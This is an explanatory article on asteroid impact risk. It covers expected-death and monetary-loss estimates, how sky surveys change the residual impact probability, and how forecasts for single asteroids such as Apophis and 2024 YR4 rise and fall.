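Clark Chapman and David Morrison published the first full estimate of this kind in *Nature* in 1994. They based the damage from smaller impacts on the effects of nuclear weapons. They assumed that the impact of an object above a threshold size would kill at least a quarter of the world's population. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, gives their result as 3,000 deaths a year for a threshold of 1.5 km.

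In 1993, Morrison and colleagues estimated that an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe would kill 1.5 billion people, and that about two occur every million years. Multiplying the death toll by the yearly frequency gives an expected loss of 3,000 deaths a year (1.5 billion × 2 × 10⁻⁶), or a yearly risk of about one in 2 million for each person. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would be far worse, but at one in 100 million years it adds only about 50 deaths a year. Most of the expected loss comes from impacts just large enough to cause a global catastrophe, because these are the most frequent ones that can kill on that scale.

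More recent figures appear to confirm the result. The 2017 rate for objects larger than 1 km is 1.55 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and a quarter of 7.6 billion people is 1.9 billion, which gives

1.55 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.9 billion ≈ 2,900 deaths a year

However, the agreement is partly a coincidence, because this calculation uses the rate for 1 km objects, while Chapman and Morrison's threshold was 1.5 km. At 1.6 km the 2017 count has only 393 objects, and the same calculation gives about 1,200 deaths a year.

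According to Boslough, Chapman and Morrison thought the true threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 km. The table shows the expected deaths per year for several thresholds and death tolls, using the 2017 count and a population of 7.6 billion. The numbers of objects larger than 500 m and 3 km are interpolated with the slopes given earlier.

| Global effects begin at | 10% of humanity dies | 25% dies | 50% dies |
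|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 3,600 | 8,900 | 18,000 |
| 1 km | 1,200 | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 1.6 km | 500 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 3 km | 100 | 240 | 480 |

The expected loss varies by a factor of almost 200 across the table, although the asteroids are the same. The two methods of counting objects larger than 1 km differed by only 8%. Better telescopes would therefore do little to narrow the range of losses, which depends on the climate, farming and how well societies cope with famine. Boslough also writes that recent airburst simulations suggest that smaller asteroids than expected could cause a global catastrophe.

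### The 2017 estimate

Stokes and colleagues replaced the sudden threshold with a gradual one. In their simulations, half of all 1 km asteroids have global effects, as do all those larger than 1.6 km. The average death toll is 111 million at 1 km, less than 2% of humanity, and it does not reach a quarter until about 3 km. Their published totals for the whole population of potentially hazardous objects, grouped here into wider bands, are as follows:

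| Diameter | Local deaths a year | Tsunami deaths a year | Deaths a year from global effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–100 m | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 100–317 m | 16 | 0.4 | Under 0.1 |
| 317 m–1 km | 6.4 | 0.8 | 185 |
| 1–2 km | 17 | 1.6 | 1,740 |
| 2–10 km | 6.5 | 0.2 | 510 |
| All sizes | 47 | 3 | 2,435 |

The total of about 2,500 deaths a year is close to Chapman and Morrison's, but the 1–2 km row is inconsistent with the team's other figures. With one impact every 860,000 years, 1,740 deaths a year would require 1.5 billion deaths per impact, but the simulated average is only 936 million even at 2 km, the top of the band. Multiplying the simulated deaths by the impact rates, as in the example at the start of this section, gives about 440 deaths a year for this band and about 1,200 for all sizes, roughly half the published total. The discrepancy may come from converting the 56 simulated sizes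 to the bands in the published table, which the team says required assumptions that affect the results.

The team's best-known figure is much lower, at about 180 casualties a year. It covers only objects that would still be undiscovered at the start of 2023, and astronomers had already found most of the largest ones. It may also be too high if it relied on the same conversion. Other estimates of the risk from undiscovered objects are similar. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) predicts about 150 deaths a year once surveys have found 90% of the asteroids larger than 1 km, and Boslough gives about 100.

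Global effects account for 95% of the 180 casualties a year, and local damage on land for nearly all the rest, about 9. If global effects killed half as many people as the team assumed, the total would drop to about 95. The total therefore depends mostly on an estimate of how many people would die in a kind of disaster that nobody has observed.

### Putting a money value on the loss

Stokes and colleagues valued the yearly loss at about $757 million, in 2017 dollars. They counted $2.08 million for each death and $1.77 million for the property destroyed per death. For 180 deaths, these two values come to

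180 × ($2.08 million + $1.77 million) = $693 million

The remaining $64 million presumably covers injuries and lesser damage, which the team counted as fractions of a death. For example, a person exposed to a blast of 1 to 2 pounds per square inch counts as 0.105 of a death, and one exposed to 4 to 10 pounds per square inch counts as 0.593.

The first value is the value of a statistical life, which economists use to put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure was equivalent to $10.4 million in 2017. The team compared studies from different countries and found typical values of 78% of the US figure in five developed countries and 17% in four places it classed as developing. It chose 20% for the whole world. Three of those four places were South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, which are much richer than most of the developing world, so a more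 representative sample might have given a lower figure. But many people would object to valuing people's lives by their country's wealth, and using the US figure for everyone would raise the yearly loss to about $2.2 billion.

The property value per death comes from nearly 5,000 natural disasters between 2004 and 2013, which did $1.6 trillion of damage and killed just over a million people. That value is reasonable for an asteroid that destroys a city, but not for a global catastrophe, in which most victims would die of hunger while buildings remained intact. If 1.9 billion people died, it would imply property losses of about $3,400 trillion, or 43 years of the world's entire output. The team's 2003 method used 20 years of output per person, or about $210,000 per death, and would reduce the yearly total to about $410 million. Depending on which reasonable money values are used, the same 180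 deaths give an expected loss of between $0.4 billion and $2.2 billion a year.

The astronomer Martin Rees got a result of a similar order of magnitude from a much simpler calculation. He told the *Guardian* in 2015 that reducing the asteroid risk was worth $1 billion a year. According to Boslough, Rees assumed that an impact every few million years would kill a billion people, with each life worth several million dollars, and that recovery would cost ten years of world output. With $3 million per life and one impact in 4 million years, the expected loss is ($3,000 trillion + $1,000 trillion)/4 million, or $1 billion a year.

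Boslough doubts that such values reflect what governments will pay. He notes that rescuers in the Mediterranean saved 100,000 migrants in 2014 for about $1,000 each, and that the European Union then cut the funding. He prefers to count deaths rather than dollars, so that every life has the same weight. Counting deaths avoids pricing a life, but a government setting a budget still needs some way to compare deaths with costs.

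### Whether to average a rare catastrophe

Many people find these averages hard to believe, because there is no confirmed case of an asteroid killing anyone. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* reports Chapman and Morrison's conclusion that a person is as likely to die in an impact as in a plane crash. *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* compares yearly deaths from impacts to those from floods and earthquakes. But planes crash and rivers flood every year, while at the 2017 rate, 99.98% of centuries would pass without an impact by an object larger than 1 km.

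The objection is that no actual year has a toll near the average of 2,900 deaths. Almost every year has none, and about one in 645,000 has 1.9 billion. The standard deviation of the yearly toll is about 2.4 million, some 800 times the average. Boslough calls the average "flawed and confusing" and writes that the expected number of deaths in a year is zero. Strictly, zero is the most likely number and the expected number is the average, though the two are easy to confuse.

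The average is also the same for a hazard that kills 180 people every year and one that kills 180 million once in a million years. Some people would consider the second much worse, because it could make governments and food supplies collapse everywhere at once. An insurer can rely on averages because it collects premiums from many customers and pays claims to a few at a time. After a global catastrophe, no unaffected countries would be left to help the others recover. Morrison and colleagues report that experts' judgements of risk closely follow expected deaths, while the public also responds to dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe.

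Mathias and colleagues therefore prefer to show the whole range of outcomes, for example as the yearly chance that an impact will affect at least 10,000 people, or at least a million. A government can then decide what chance of each it will tolerate.

The argument for using the average is that officials have to compare a budget, which is a single amount of money, with what the same money would do elsewhere. Boslough criticizes the average but uses it because it is fairly easy to estimate and gives people equal weight wherever they live. Stokes and colleagues consider averages meaningful only over very long periods, but find them useful for comparing surveys.

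The average is the right measure for someone who thinks a billion deaths are a billion times as bad as one. Anyone who thinks they are worse than that should give extra weight to the largest impacts and say how much. For example, doubling the weight of deaths from global effects would raise the 2017 figure from 180 to about 350.

### Counting extinction

All these estimates count only people alive at the time of the impact, so the risk of extinction adds little to the total. Morrison and colleagues put the chance that a large comet would wipe out humanity at less than one in 100 million a year. For a population of 8 billion, that is an expected loss of fewer than 80 lives a year.

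Counting the people who would otherwise have lived later makes the expected loss much larger. If extinction prevented a trillion future lives, the same probability would give an expected loss of 10,000 lives a year, more than that from all the other impacts in the 2017 estimate combined. The result is proportional to the number of future lives, which nobody can measure. With 100 billion, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives a year.

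Boslough considers the more extreme view that the human species has infinite value. Any nonzero chance of extinction then gives an infinite expected loss. He asks whether it would be worth wrecking the economy to prevent something that will almost certainly not happen in the foreseeable future. An infinite value also gives no way to choose between programmes, since halving the chance of extinction and reducing it by a millionth would both be worth an infinite amount.

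Including extinction would also change which objects matter most. Boslough puts the current risk from 10 km asteroids at zero, because astronomers would already have found one on a collision course. A large comet could still arrive from the outer solar system, so long-period comets would account for much more than 1% of the total risk if the expected loss included future generations.

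## How a survey changes the probability of an impact

The impact rates used so far treat all asteroids alike. A near-Earth object whose orbit is unknown has, on average, a chance of about one in 6 million of hitting the Earth in the next century (100 × 1.66 × 10⁻⁹). Once astronomers have tracked the object for long enough to calculate its path, they can replace this average with its own chance of impact in that century, which is usually close to zero and very rarely close to one.

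After a survey, most of the remaining risk comes from objects that nobody has found. This is the residual risk.

### The residual impact rate

The fraction of objects still undiscovered is one minus the completeness. Completeness varies with size, so a forecaster works out the number of undiscovered objects in each size band, multiplies it by the per-object impact probability, and adds up the bands:

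residual impact rate = Σ (1 − completeness) × number of objects × per-object impact probability

The formula excludes known objects because, as Stokes and colleagues explain, astronomers know that none will hit Earth in the next 50 to 100 years. The table applies the formula's first two terms to objects larger than 1 km, using the team's 2017 figures.

| Diameter | Objects | Fraction undiscovered | Undiscovered objects |
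|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00–1.26 km | 308 | 10.7% | 33.0 |
| 1.26–1.58 km | 233 | 7.3% | 16.9 |
| 1.58–2.00 km | 161 | 4.9% | 7.9 |
| 2.00–2.51 km | 99 | 3.5% | 3.4 |
| 2.51–3.16 km | 56 | 2.6% | 1.5 |
| 3.16–3.98 km | 37 | 2.2% | 0.81 |
| 3.98–5.01 km | 20 | 2.0% | 0.41 |
| 5.01–6.31 km | 12 | 1.7% | 0.21 |
| 6.31–10 km | 4 | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Over 10 km | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 934 | 6.9% | 64 |

The last column corrects two misplaced decimal points in the published values, from 0.081 to 0.81 and from 0.021 to 0.21. The corrected values leave 0.67 undiscovered objects larger than 4 km, which agrees with the team's text, where 40 objects are known out of an estimated 40.67.

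With 64 objects undiscovered, the residual impact rate is 64 × 1.66 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.06 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one impact in 9.4 million years. The rate for all 934 objects is one impact in 645,000 years.

### The two possible results

For someone with no survey, the chance of an impact by an object larger than 1 km in the next century is 934 × 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.000155, or 1 in 6,450. Out of 10 million centuries that all look the same to this person, about 1,550 would contain such an impact.

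Suppose a survey finds 870 of the 934 objects and works out their orbits. In about 1,444 of the 10 million centuries, or 1 in 6,900, astronomers discover that one of the 870 will hit. In the other centuries, all 870 will miss, but about 106 of these centuries still contain an impact by one of the 64 undiscovered objects. If the survey finds no object that will hit, the chance of an impact is therefore about 1 in 94,000.

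The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, equals the starting risk:

0.0001444 × 1 + 0.9998556 × 0.0000106 = 0.000155

Searching for asteroids does not move any of them, so a survey does not change the probability of an impact on average. It only distinguishes the centuries in which a known object will hit from those in which none will. Before the search, the large chance of a small decrease in the estimated probability exactly balances the small chance of a large increase.

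Astronomers have found no object of this size on a collision course. The right estimate for the next century is therefore the one for a clean result, about 15 times lower than the estimate without a survey.

The calculation treats each known object's probability of impact as exactly zero or one. This is a good approximation for large asteroids that astronomers have observed for a long time, but a newly found object can have a probability in between until they have tracked it for longer.

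### The effect on expected deaths

The expected number of deaths per year falls in the same way. Stokes and colleagues' published totals add up to about 2,500 deaths a year for the whole population of objects. Multiplying the deaths in each size band by the fraction of objects undiscovered in 2017 leaves about 190 a year, close to the team's own figure of 180 for the start of 2023. The team's simulated death tolls give a lower total of about 1,200 deaths a year, which the same calculation reduces to about 70.

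Either way, expected deaths fall by more than 90%, because the surveys found most of the large objects, even though they had found hardly any of the 5 million larger than 20 m. Less deadly impacts also make up more of the remaining risk. According to Stokes and colleagues, the yearly chance of an impact that kills at least 10,000 people is about the same for the whole population as for the objects that would remain after a much better survey. The chance of an impact that kills at least a million is about a hundred times lower for the remaining objects.

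These reductions apply only after a clean result. For objects larger than 1 km, the published figures imply about 228,000 expected deaths over a century. About 214,000 of these come from the 1 in 6,900 chance that a known object will hit, and 14,000 from undiscovered objects. Before the search, the expected toll is the same with or without a survey, unless people can use the warning to deflect the asteroid or prepare for it. The survey would provide a warning for 94% of the expected deaths.

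### How much surveys have found

Completeness, the share of asteroids already found, drops steeply as size decreases. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (Hadjara, Pomazan et al., 2026) gives about 95% for asteroids larger than 1 km, 40% for those between 140 m and 1 km, and 10% for those between 45 and 140 m. NASA's August 2025 count gives 95% above 1 km and 45% above 140 m. In February 2026, Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, gave a slightly lower figure of about 40% of some 25,000 asteroids larger than 140 m (The Washington Times, 2026).

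Other estimates fit the same pattern. Deam and colleagues give 90–95% for asteroids larger than 1 km and 26–34% for those larger than about 100 m. Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth* gives about 30% for those between 100 and 300 m.

The next table converts these figures into probabilities, using the 2017 per-object impact probability. The first two rows use NASA's counts. The last row combines those counts with the 2017 estimate of 230,000 objects above 50 m and Hadjara and colleagues' figure of 10%.

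| Larger than | Found | Chance in a century, no survey | Chance in a century, from undiscovered objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 95% | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 140 m | 45% | 1 in 240 | 1 in 430 |
| 50 m | 14% | 1 in 27 | 1 in 31 |

Surveys have thus greatly changed the forecast for the largest impacts, but have changed it very little for an impact like Tunguska. The 14% in the last row is uncertain, but the true figure cannot be much higher. About 43,000 near-Earth asteroids are known, of which more than 11,000 are larger than 140 m. Even if all 43,000 were larger than 50 m, completeness above 50 m would be only 19%.

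The search for 140 m asteroids is progressing slowly. Nugent and colleagues counted 10,502 known objects of this size in mid-2023, and NASA counted 11,373 about two years later, an increase of roughly 400 a year. A US law required NASA to find 90% of all objects this size by 2020, but at this pace that would take nearly 30 more years.

### Why estimates of completeness disagree

Nugent and colleagues averaged three estimates of the share of 140 m objects that have been found: 38%, 47% and 55%. Astronomers know how many objects they have found, so the disagreement is mainly about how many exist.

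Part of the difference comes from how each study defines the group. The estimates of 47% and 55% are for objects with an H below 22, the usual proxy for a diameter above 140 m. The 38% comes from a 2023 study by Grav and others, and *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) describes it as the completeness for diameters above 140 m. A dark asteroid 140 m across, with an albedo of 0.05, has an H of about 23.1, so it belongs to the group defined by diameter but not the one defined by brightness. Dark asteroids are harder for ordinary telescopes to find, so including them lowers the completeness.

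Brightness values (H) also change as they are recalculated, which can affect completeness estimates. Nugent and colleagues report that Grav's team considered its result consistent with the 55% estimate after accounting for recent recalculations of H. In the 2017 table, completeness was 38% for objects with an H below 21.75 and 29% for those with an H below 22.25, a difference of nine percentage points for half a magnitude.

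The disagreement changes the residual risk by a factor of two. If the 10,502 objects known in 2023 were 38% of the total, about 17,100 remained undiscovered, and the residual chance of an impact in a century would be 1 in 350. If they were 55%, about 8,600 remained undiscovered, and the chance would be 1 in 700.

When a survey is nearly complete, even a tiny correction can have a large effect. Stokes and colleagues originally estimated that there were 990 objects larger than 1 km. Astronomers had found 878, which left 112. The team then noticed that the catalogue rounds H to the nearest tenth, and that this had shifted the edges of their size bands by 0.05. Correcting the error reduced the total to 934 and the number undiscovered to 56. The estimated residual risk halved without the discovery of a single asteroid. (The 64 in the table above comes from the team's completeness estimates for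 each band, which do not quite match this simple subtraction.)

The residual-risk formula may be slightly pessimistic, because it assumes that undiscovered objects are as likely to hit the Earth as known ones. Stokes and colleagues note that surveys detect slow-moving objects more easily, and the Earth's gravity makes slow objects more likely to hit. Surveys have therefore probably removed a larger share of the risk than the share of objects they have found.

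### The Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should greatly increase the number of known asteroids. It has an 8-metre-class telescope and a 3.2-gigapixel camera, according to *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST*. It usually photographs each part of its survey area twice in a night, 30 minutes apart, and returns every three or four nights. An asteroid moves noticeably against the stars between the two photographs.

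Rubin released its first images in June 2025, and its builders finished commissioning it that October. At the end of June 2026 it began the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST), a ten-year survey of the southern sky, as UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026) reports. Five months later, the survey had not yet visibly raised the overall number of discoveries. ESA counted 309 newly designated near-Earth objects in November 2026, and the year's total was still behind 2025's.

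*Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulates the full survey and predicts about 90,000 new near-Earth objects. Rubin alone would detect 91% of those larger than 1 km and 72% of those larger than 140 m. An earlier study estimated 75% for those larger than 140 m. The result depends little on the exact observing schedule.

Rubin will detect many objects that astronomers already know, so its 72% cannot be added to today's 45%. If the two sets of discoveries were independent, both would miss 0.55 × 0.28 = 0.15 of the objects, and the combined completeness would be 85%. The true figure will probably be lower, because an asteroid that is hard to detect with one telescope is often hard to detect with others. A completeness between 72% and 85% would reduce the residual chance of a 140 m impact in a century from 1 in 430 to between 1 in 860 and 1 in 1,600, if none of the new objects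 is on a collision course.

After detecting a moving point of light, astronomers need further observations to calculate its orbit, and they have to decide which objects to observe first. At present they use a score that estimates how likely a new object is to be a near-Earth object. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) reports that this score catches 98.4% of real near-Earth objects, but that 31.8% of the objects it selects are something else. The share of false candidates would be much higher for Rubin, because it can detect faint main-belt asteroids that are not yet in any catalogue. The paper proposes a method that lowers the share on today's candidate list to 22.1% without missing more near-Earth objects. An object that astronomers detect but do not follow up still counts towards the residual risk.

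The share of all asteroids that Rubin finds is also not quite the quantity that matters to someone living under the path of one. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) instead simulates asteroids that are going to hit the Earth:

| Diameter of impactor | Rubin discovers before impact |
|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 79.7% |
| 50–140 m | 50.3% |
| 20–50 m | 26.8% |
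| 10–20 m | 10.5% |

These percentages include asteroids discovered too late to deflect. Rubin found only 39% of the impactors larger than 140 m, and 10% of those between 50 and 140 m, more than a year before impact. It typically found those smaller than 50 m only weeks before impact, enough time to evacuate an area but not to send a spacecraft. The study recommends combining Rubin with a survey that covers the whole sky more often but less deeply.

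### NEO Surveyor

NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, specifically to find near-Earth objects. *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset* (2025) gives 2027 as the planned launch year. The spacecraft was still in development in late October 2026, when technicians were inspecting its sunshade (NASA, *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*, 2026).

The telescope will detect infrared light, which asteroids give off as heat. A dark asteroid absorbs more sunlight than a bright one and so becomes slightly warmer, which makes it easy to see in the infrared. Heat measurements also give a better estimate of size than visible brightness alone, so they should help settle the disagreement over how many objects are larger than 140 m. NEO Surveyor will work from a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun, where it can search parts of the sky near the Sun that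 telescopes on the ground cannot. It will scan its search region about every 13 days.

*Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* concludes that Rubin will need help from existing surveys and NEO Surveyor to reach 90% completeness at 140 m. Stokes and colleagues concluded in 2017 that reaching this goal required a space telescope, and estimated that suitable systems would take 9 to 25 years, depending on technology and budget. At 90% completeness, the residual chance of a 140 m impact in a century would be about 1 in 2,400. Stokes and colleagues expected the same search to reduce the residual loss from 180 deaths a year to fewer than 80, largely because it would also find most of the remaining objects larger than 1 km.

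### Objects near the Sun

Telescopes on the ground cannot observe close to the Sun because the sky there is too bright. The Chelyabinsk asteroid approached from this direction, and nobody detected it before it reached the atmosphere. ESA's *Discovery Statistics* lists small objects and those with orbits inside Earth's as the hardest to find.

A large asteroid can also stay hidden behind the Sun for decades. Stokes and colleagues give the example of one whose average distance from the Sun is within 1% of the Earth's. It takes almost exactly a year to orbit the Sun, so if it is on the far side now, it will stay roughly opposite the Earth for about 30 years. A more sensitive telescope on the ground would not speed up its discovery.

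Discovery records suggest that many of the remaining large asteroids are of this elusive kind. In the decade before 2017, the discovery rate for large asteroids fell by about a factor of three, after allowing for improvements in the surveys. The drop was similar in all the larger size bands, which suggests that astronomers were mainly waiting for the last few objects to come into view. Stokes and colleagues estimated that it would take about 40 years at the existing level of effort to reduce the number undiscovered from 56 to one. On that schedule, about 20 should have been left by August 2025. NASA's estimate was still 50, although revisions to the estimated total may explain part of the difference.

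Hadjara and colleagues propose putting telescopes on the Moon, where there is no air to scatter sunlight. They estimate that this could add as much as five or six hours of warning for an approaching object. That would help evacuate people from the path of a small asteroid, but would not be enough time to deflect one.

### Comets

No planned survey can produce a useful catalogue of long-period comets, because most of them are too far away to see until shortly before they arrive. Astronomers rarely discover one beyond the orbit of Jupiter, and from there the comet takes only about nine months to reach Earth's orbit. The comet's path is also hard to predict, because escaping gas pushes it slightly off course.

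Stokes and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Paul Chodas altered the orbits of two real comets so that they would hit the Earth, then calculated how the impact probability would have grown as observations came in. For Hyakutake, which astronomers discovered only two months before its closest approach, the probability reached 5% 50 days before impact and 50% only in the last 20 days. For the much larger Hale-Bopp, it reached 5% a year before impact but did not pass 50% until the last three months.

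Comets will make up a growing share of the risk as surveys find more asteroids. Stokes and colleagues estimate that comets account for about 1% of the total risk, which would be 25 of 2,500 deaths a year. If undiscovered asteroids account for 180 deaths a year, comets would account for about 12% of the combined remaining deaths. If better surveys reduced the asteroid figure to 80, the comet share would rise to about 24%.

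Short-period comets, which return at least every 200 years, are easier to catalogue, but some still arrive with little notice. In 1999 a spacecraft that observes the Sun discovered a comet at least 100 m across, and a month later, in June, the comet passed Earth within five times the Moon's distance. Surveys might also be missing objects from outside the solar system, such as 'Oumuamua, though Nugent and colleagues think these are probably rare.

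### How long a clean result lasts

A finding that no known asteroid will hit Earth holds only for as long as astronomers can calculate the orbits accurately. Small errors in an asteroid's measured position grow with time, and each close pass by a planet magnifies them. Some orbits are predictable for several centuries and others for much less, but Stokes and colleagues treat known objects as safe for only 50 to 100 years. Beyond that, a forecaster with no better information has to return to the average impact rate.

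Over a thousand years, the chance of an impact by an object larger than 1 km is 1 in 645 without a survey. With the 2017 catalogue, the chance for the first century is lower by a factor of 15, but the chance for each of the other nine is unchanged. The total therefore falls by only 9%, to 1 in 711.

The catalogue itself goes out of date much more slowly. Deam and colleagues note that objects stay in near-Earth space for less than 10 million years on average, so new ones must keep arriving from the asteroid belt to replace them. If the average stay were 5 million years, a new object larger than 1 km would arrive about once every 5,000 years. Future astronomers will therefore mostly need to keep observing known asteroids and extending their orbit forecasts.

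## Reading the impact probability of a single asteroid

When a survey finds an asteroid that might hit the Earth, astronomers can rarely say at once whether it will. They publish a probability, which changes as they take more measurements. In February 2025, NASA's estimate of the probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 reached 3.1% and then fell almost to zero within a week, although the asteroid's path had not changed.

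### From a few positions to a probability

A telescope measures an asteroid's position against the background stars. Each measurement has a small error, so after a few nights many slightly different orbits fit the data. Analysts find the best fit by weighted least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between measured and calculated positions, giving more weight to the more accurate measurements. They also work out how far an orbit can differ from the best fit and still agree with the data.

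The asteroid's positions on these possible orbits spread out over time, mainly along its path. A tiny error in the estimated length of the asteroid's year makes its predicted arrival too early or too late, and the error adds up with every orbit. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta from a 2032 Lunar Impact by Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) notes that the plane of this asteroid's orbit is well known, and that almost all the uncertainty is in its position along the orbit. On the date of a possible impact, its possible positions therefore form a long, thin line.

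The simplest way to estimate the probability is to draw many orbits at random from those that fit the observations, follow each one forward, and calculate the share that hit the Earth. In an example from the B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk*, 150 of 10,000 sampled orbits hit, giving a probability of 1.5%. The random error in a count of 150 is about 12, or 0.12 percentage points. Estimating a one-in-a-million chance this way would require many millions of samples, so NASA's monitoring system, Sentry, uses a method that needs less computing. ESA has a system called Aegis, and a group in Italy runs a third, NEODyS.

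The impact probability also depends on how analysts treat the measurements. Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer (2025) stress in *Reweighting the Observations* that the reliability of an orbit fit depends strongly on the weights given to the measurements. In late January 2025, NASA put the impact probability for 2024 YR4 at 0.5%, ESA at 0.99% and NEODyS at 0.89%. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, Borzych (2025) explains that some observatories had not reported their likely errors and others had used outdated star catalogues. The three teams discussed which measurements to trust, and their results moved closer together.

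### Archive images, radar and Apophis

Extending the period that the measurements cover is the fastest way to narrow the range of possible orbits, because the error in an asteroid's speed is roughly inversely proportional to the time between the first and last positions. An image from months before the discovery can therefore narrow the range more than many new ones. Astronomers calculate where the asteroid should have been and search old images for it. They call such a find a precovery.

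In December 2004, the probability that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth in 2029 reached 2.7%. According to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale level 3 alert*, the alert lasted only a few days, until astronomers found Apophis in images that the Spacewatch survey had taken three months before the discovery. This precovery ruled out the 2029 impact, but much smaller chances remained for later dates.

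The time a radar echo takes to return gives an asteroid's distance, to within a few metres at best, and the change in the echo's frequency gives its speed towards or away from the Earth. According to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026), radar observations in March 2021 reduced the uncertainty in Apophis's position at its 2029 encounter from hundreds of kilometres to a few. The observations ruled out the remaining possible impacts, including one in 2068, and ESA took Apophis off its risk list.

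Radar can observe an asteroid only while it is close, and few antennas are capable of this. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which had observed 802 near-Earth asteroids, collapsed in 2020. The next most productive antenna, a 70 m dish at Goldstone in California, was under maintenance in November 2026.

### Why the probability often rises before it falls

Suppose an asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on a line 100 Earth widths long, and the Earth covers one of those widths, so the probability of an impact is 1%. New measurements then shorten the line to 25 Earth widths. The probability rises to 4% if the Earth is still on the line and falls to zero if it isn't.

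The chance that the Earth is still inside is one in four, so the average of the two results is the starting probability:

¼ × 4% + ¾ × 0 = 1%

The table follows 10,000 such asteroids as astronomers keep cutting the range to a quarter.

| Length of range (Earth widths) | Asteroids that could still hit | Impact probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 4% |
| 6.25 | 625 | 16% |
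| 1.56 | 156 | 64% |
| Position known exactly | 100 | 100% |

The probability rises at every step for the 100 asteroids that hit, but it also rises at first for many that miss. Of the 2,500 whose probability reaches 4%, 2,400 miss. Someone who extended the trend from 1% to 4% would expect 16% next, but three times out of four the probability drops to zero.

In practice the range shrinks more gradually. If a night's measurements shorten it by 10%, the Earth stays inside the range nine times out of ten, and the impact probability rises by a ninth. One time in ten, the Earth falls outside the range and the probability drops to zero. It is therefore normal for the probability to rise in small steps and then drop suddenly when an asteroid is going to miss.

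Real ranges have no sharp ends. The possible positions usually follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and the impact probability is approximately

P = w / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation, d is the distance from the Earth to the centre of the distribution and w is the width of the Earth as a target. As σ shrinks, the first factor grows because the possible positions are packed more closely, while the second falls because the Earth is further out in the tail. With d fixed, the probability is highest when σ equals d.

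2024 YR4 will miss the Earth by about 280,000 km. At its approach speed of 13 km a second, the Earth's gravity widens the target to about 16,800 km. If the distribution had always been centred on the asteroid's true position, the impact probability would have risen from 0.65% at a σ of 1 million km to 1.5% at 280,000 km, then fallen to 0.65% at 140,000 km and 0.003% at 70,000 km. The published probability peaked at twice the 1.5% maximum because the centre of the distribution also moved as measurements came in, and for a while it was closer to the Earth.

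### What a 3% probability means

If impact forecasts are calibrated, about 3% of the asteroids given a 3% probability will hit. That group includes asteroids whose probability later rises. None of the asteroids whose probability peaks at 3% will hit, because the probability for an asteroid that hits eventually reaches 100%.

New measurements do not change a calibrated impact probability on average, so an asteroid with probability p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching a higher probability q. For example, no more than a third of asteroids at 1% should ever reach 3%.

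There are too few cases to test this against actual impacts. Borzych counts only two asteroids in 25 years, Apophis and 2024 YR4, that had at least a 1% chance of hitting and were large enough to cause local destruction. If 1% was the right figure when each reached it, there was a 98% chance that both would miss, so the misses are little evidence of whether it was right.

A weaker check is to count the alarms, meaning asteroids whose estimated impact probability reaches 1%. In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), a presentation to specialists, Davide Farnocchia of JPL put the average interval between impacts by objects of this size at about 5,000 years. The estimated probability for any asteroid tracked all the way to impact must pass through 1%, and only one in a hundred of the asteroids that reach 1% should hit, so there should be about 100 alarms per impact, or one every 50 years. The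 single alarm at this size in the two decades since Apophis is consistent with that rate, but also with many others.

### The case of 2024 YR4

An ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at 2.2 times the Moon's distance. It orbits the Sun almost exactly once every four years, so it will return in 2028 and 2032. Soon after the announcement, all three monitoring systems calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

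The table combines Borzych's record with the updates in NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). All the probabilities come from NASA.

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | – |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | – |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | – |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | – |
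| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| June 2025 | No significant risk | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | No significant risk | Ruled out |

Farnocchia expected the rise. In mid-January he simulated future measurements and found a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%, which it did. But by the p/q rule, a 70% chance of reaching 1% requires a current probability of at least 0.7%, and NASA's official figure was still 0.55% on 21 January. Either the forecast was too high or the official figure was too low. On 4 February, he told colleagues that the probability would likely drop below 0.1% by the time the asteroid faded from view, but could exceed 20% in the worst case.

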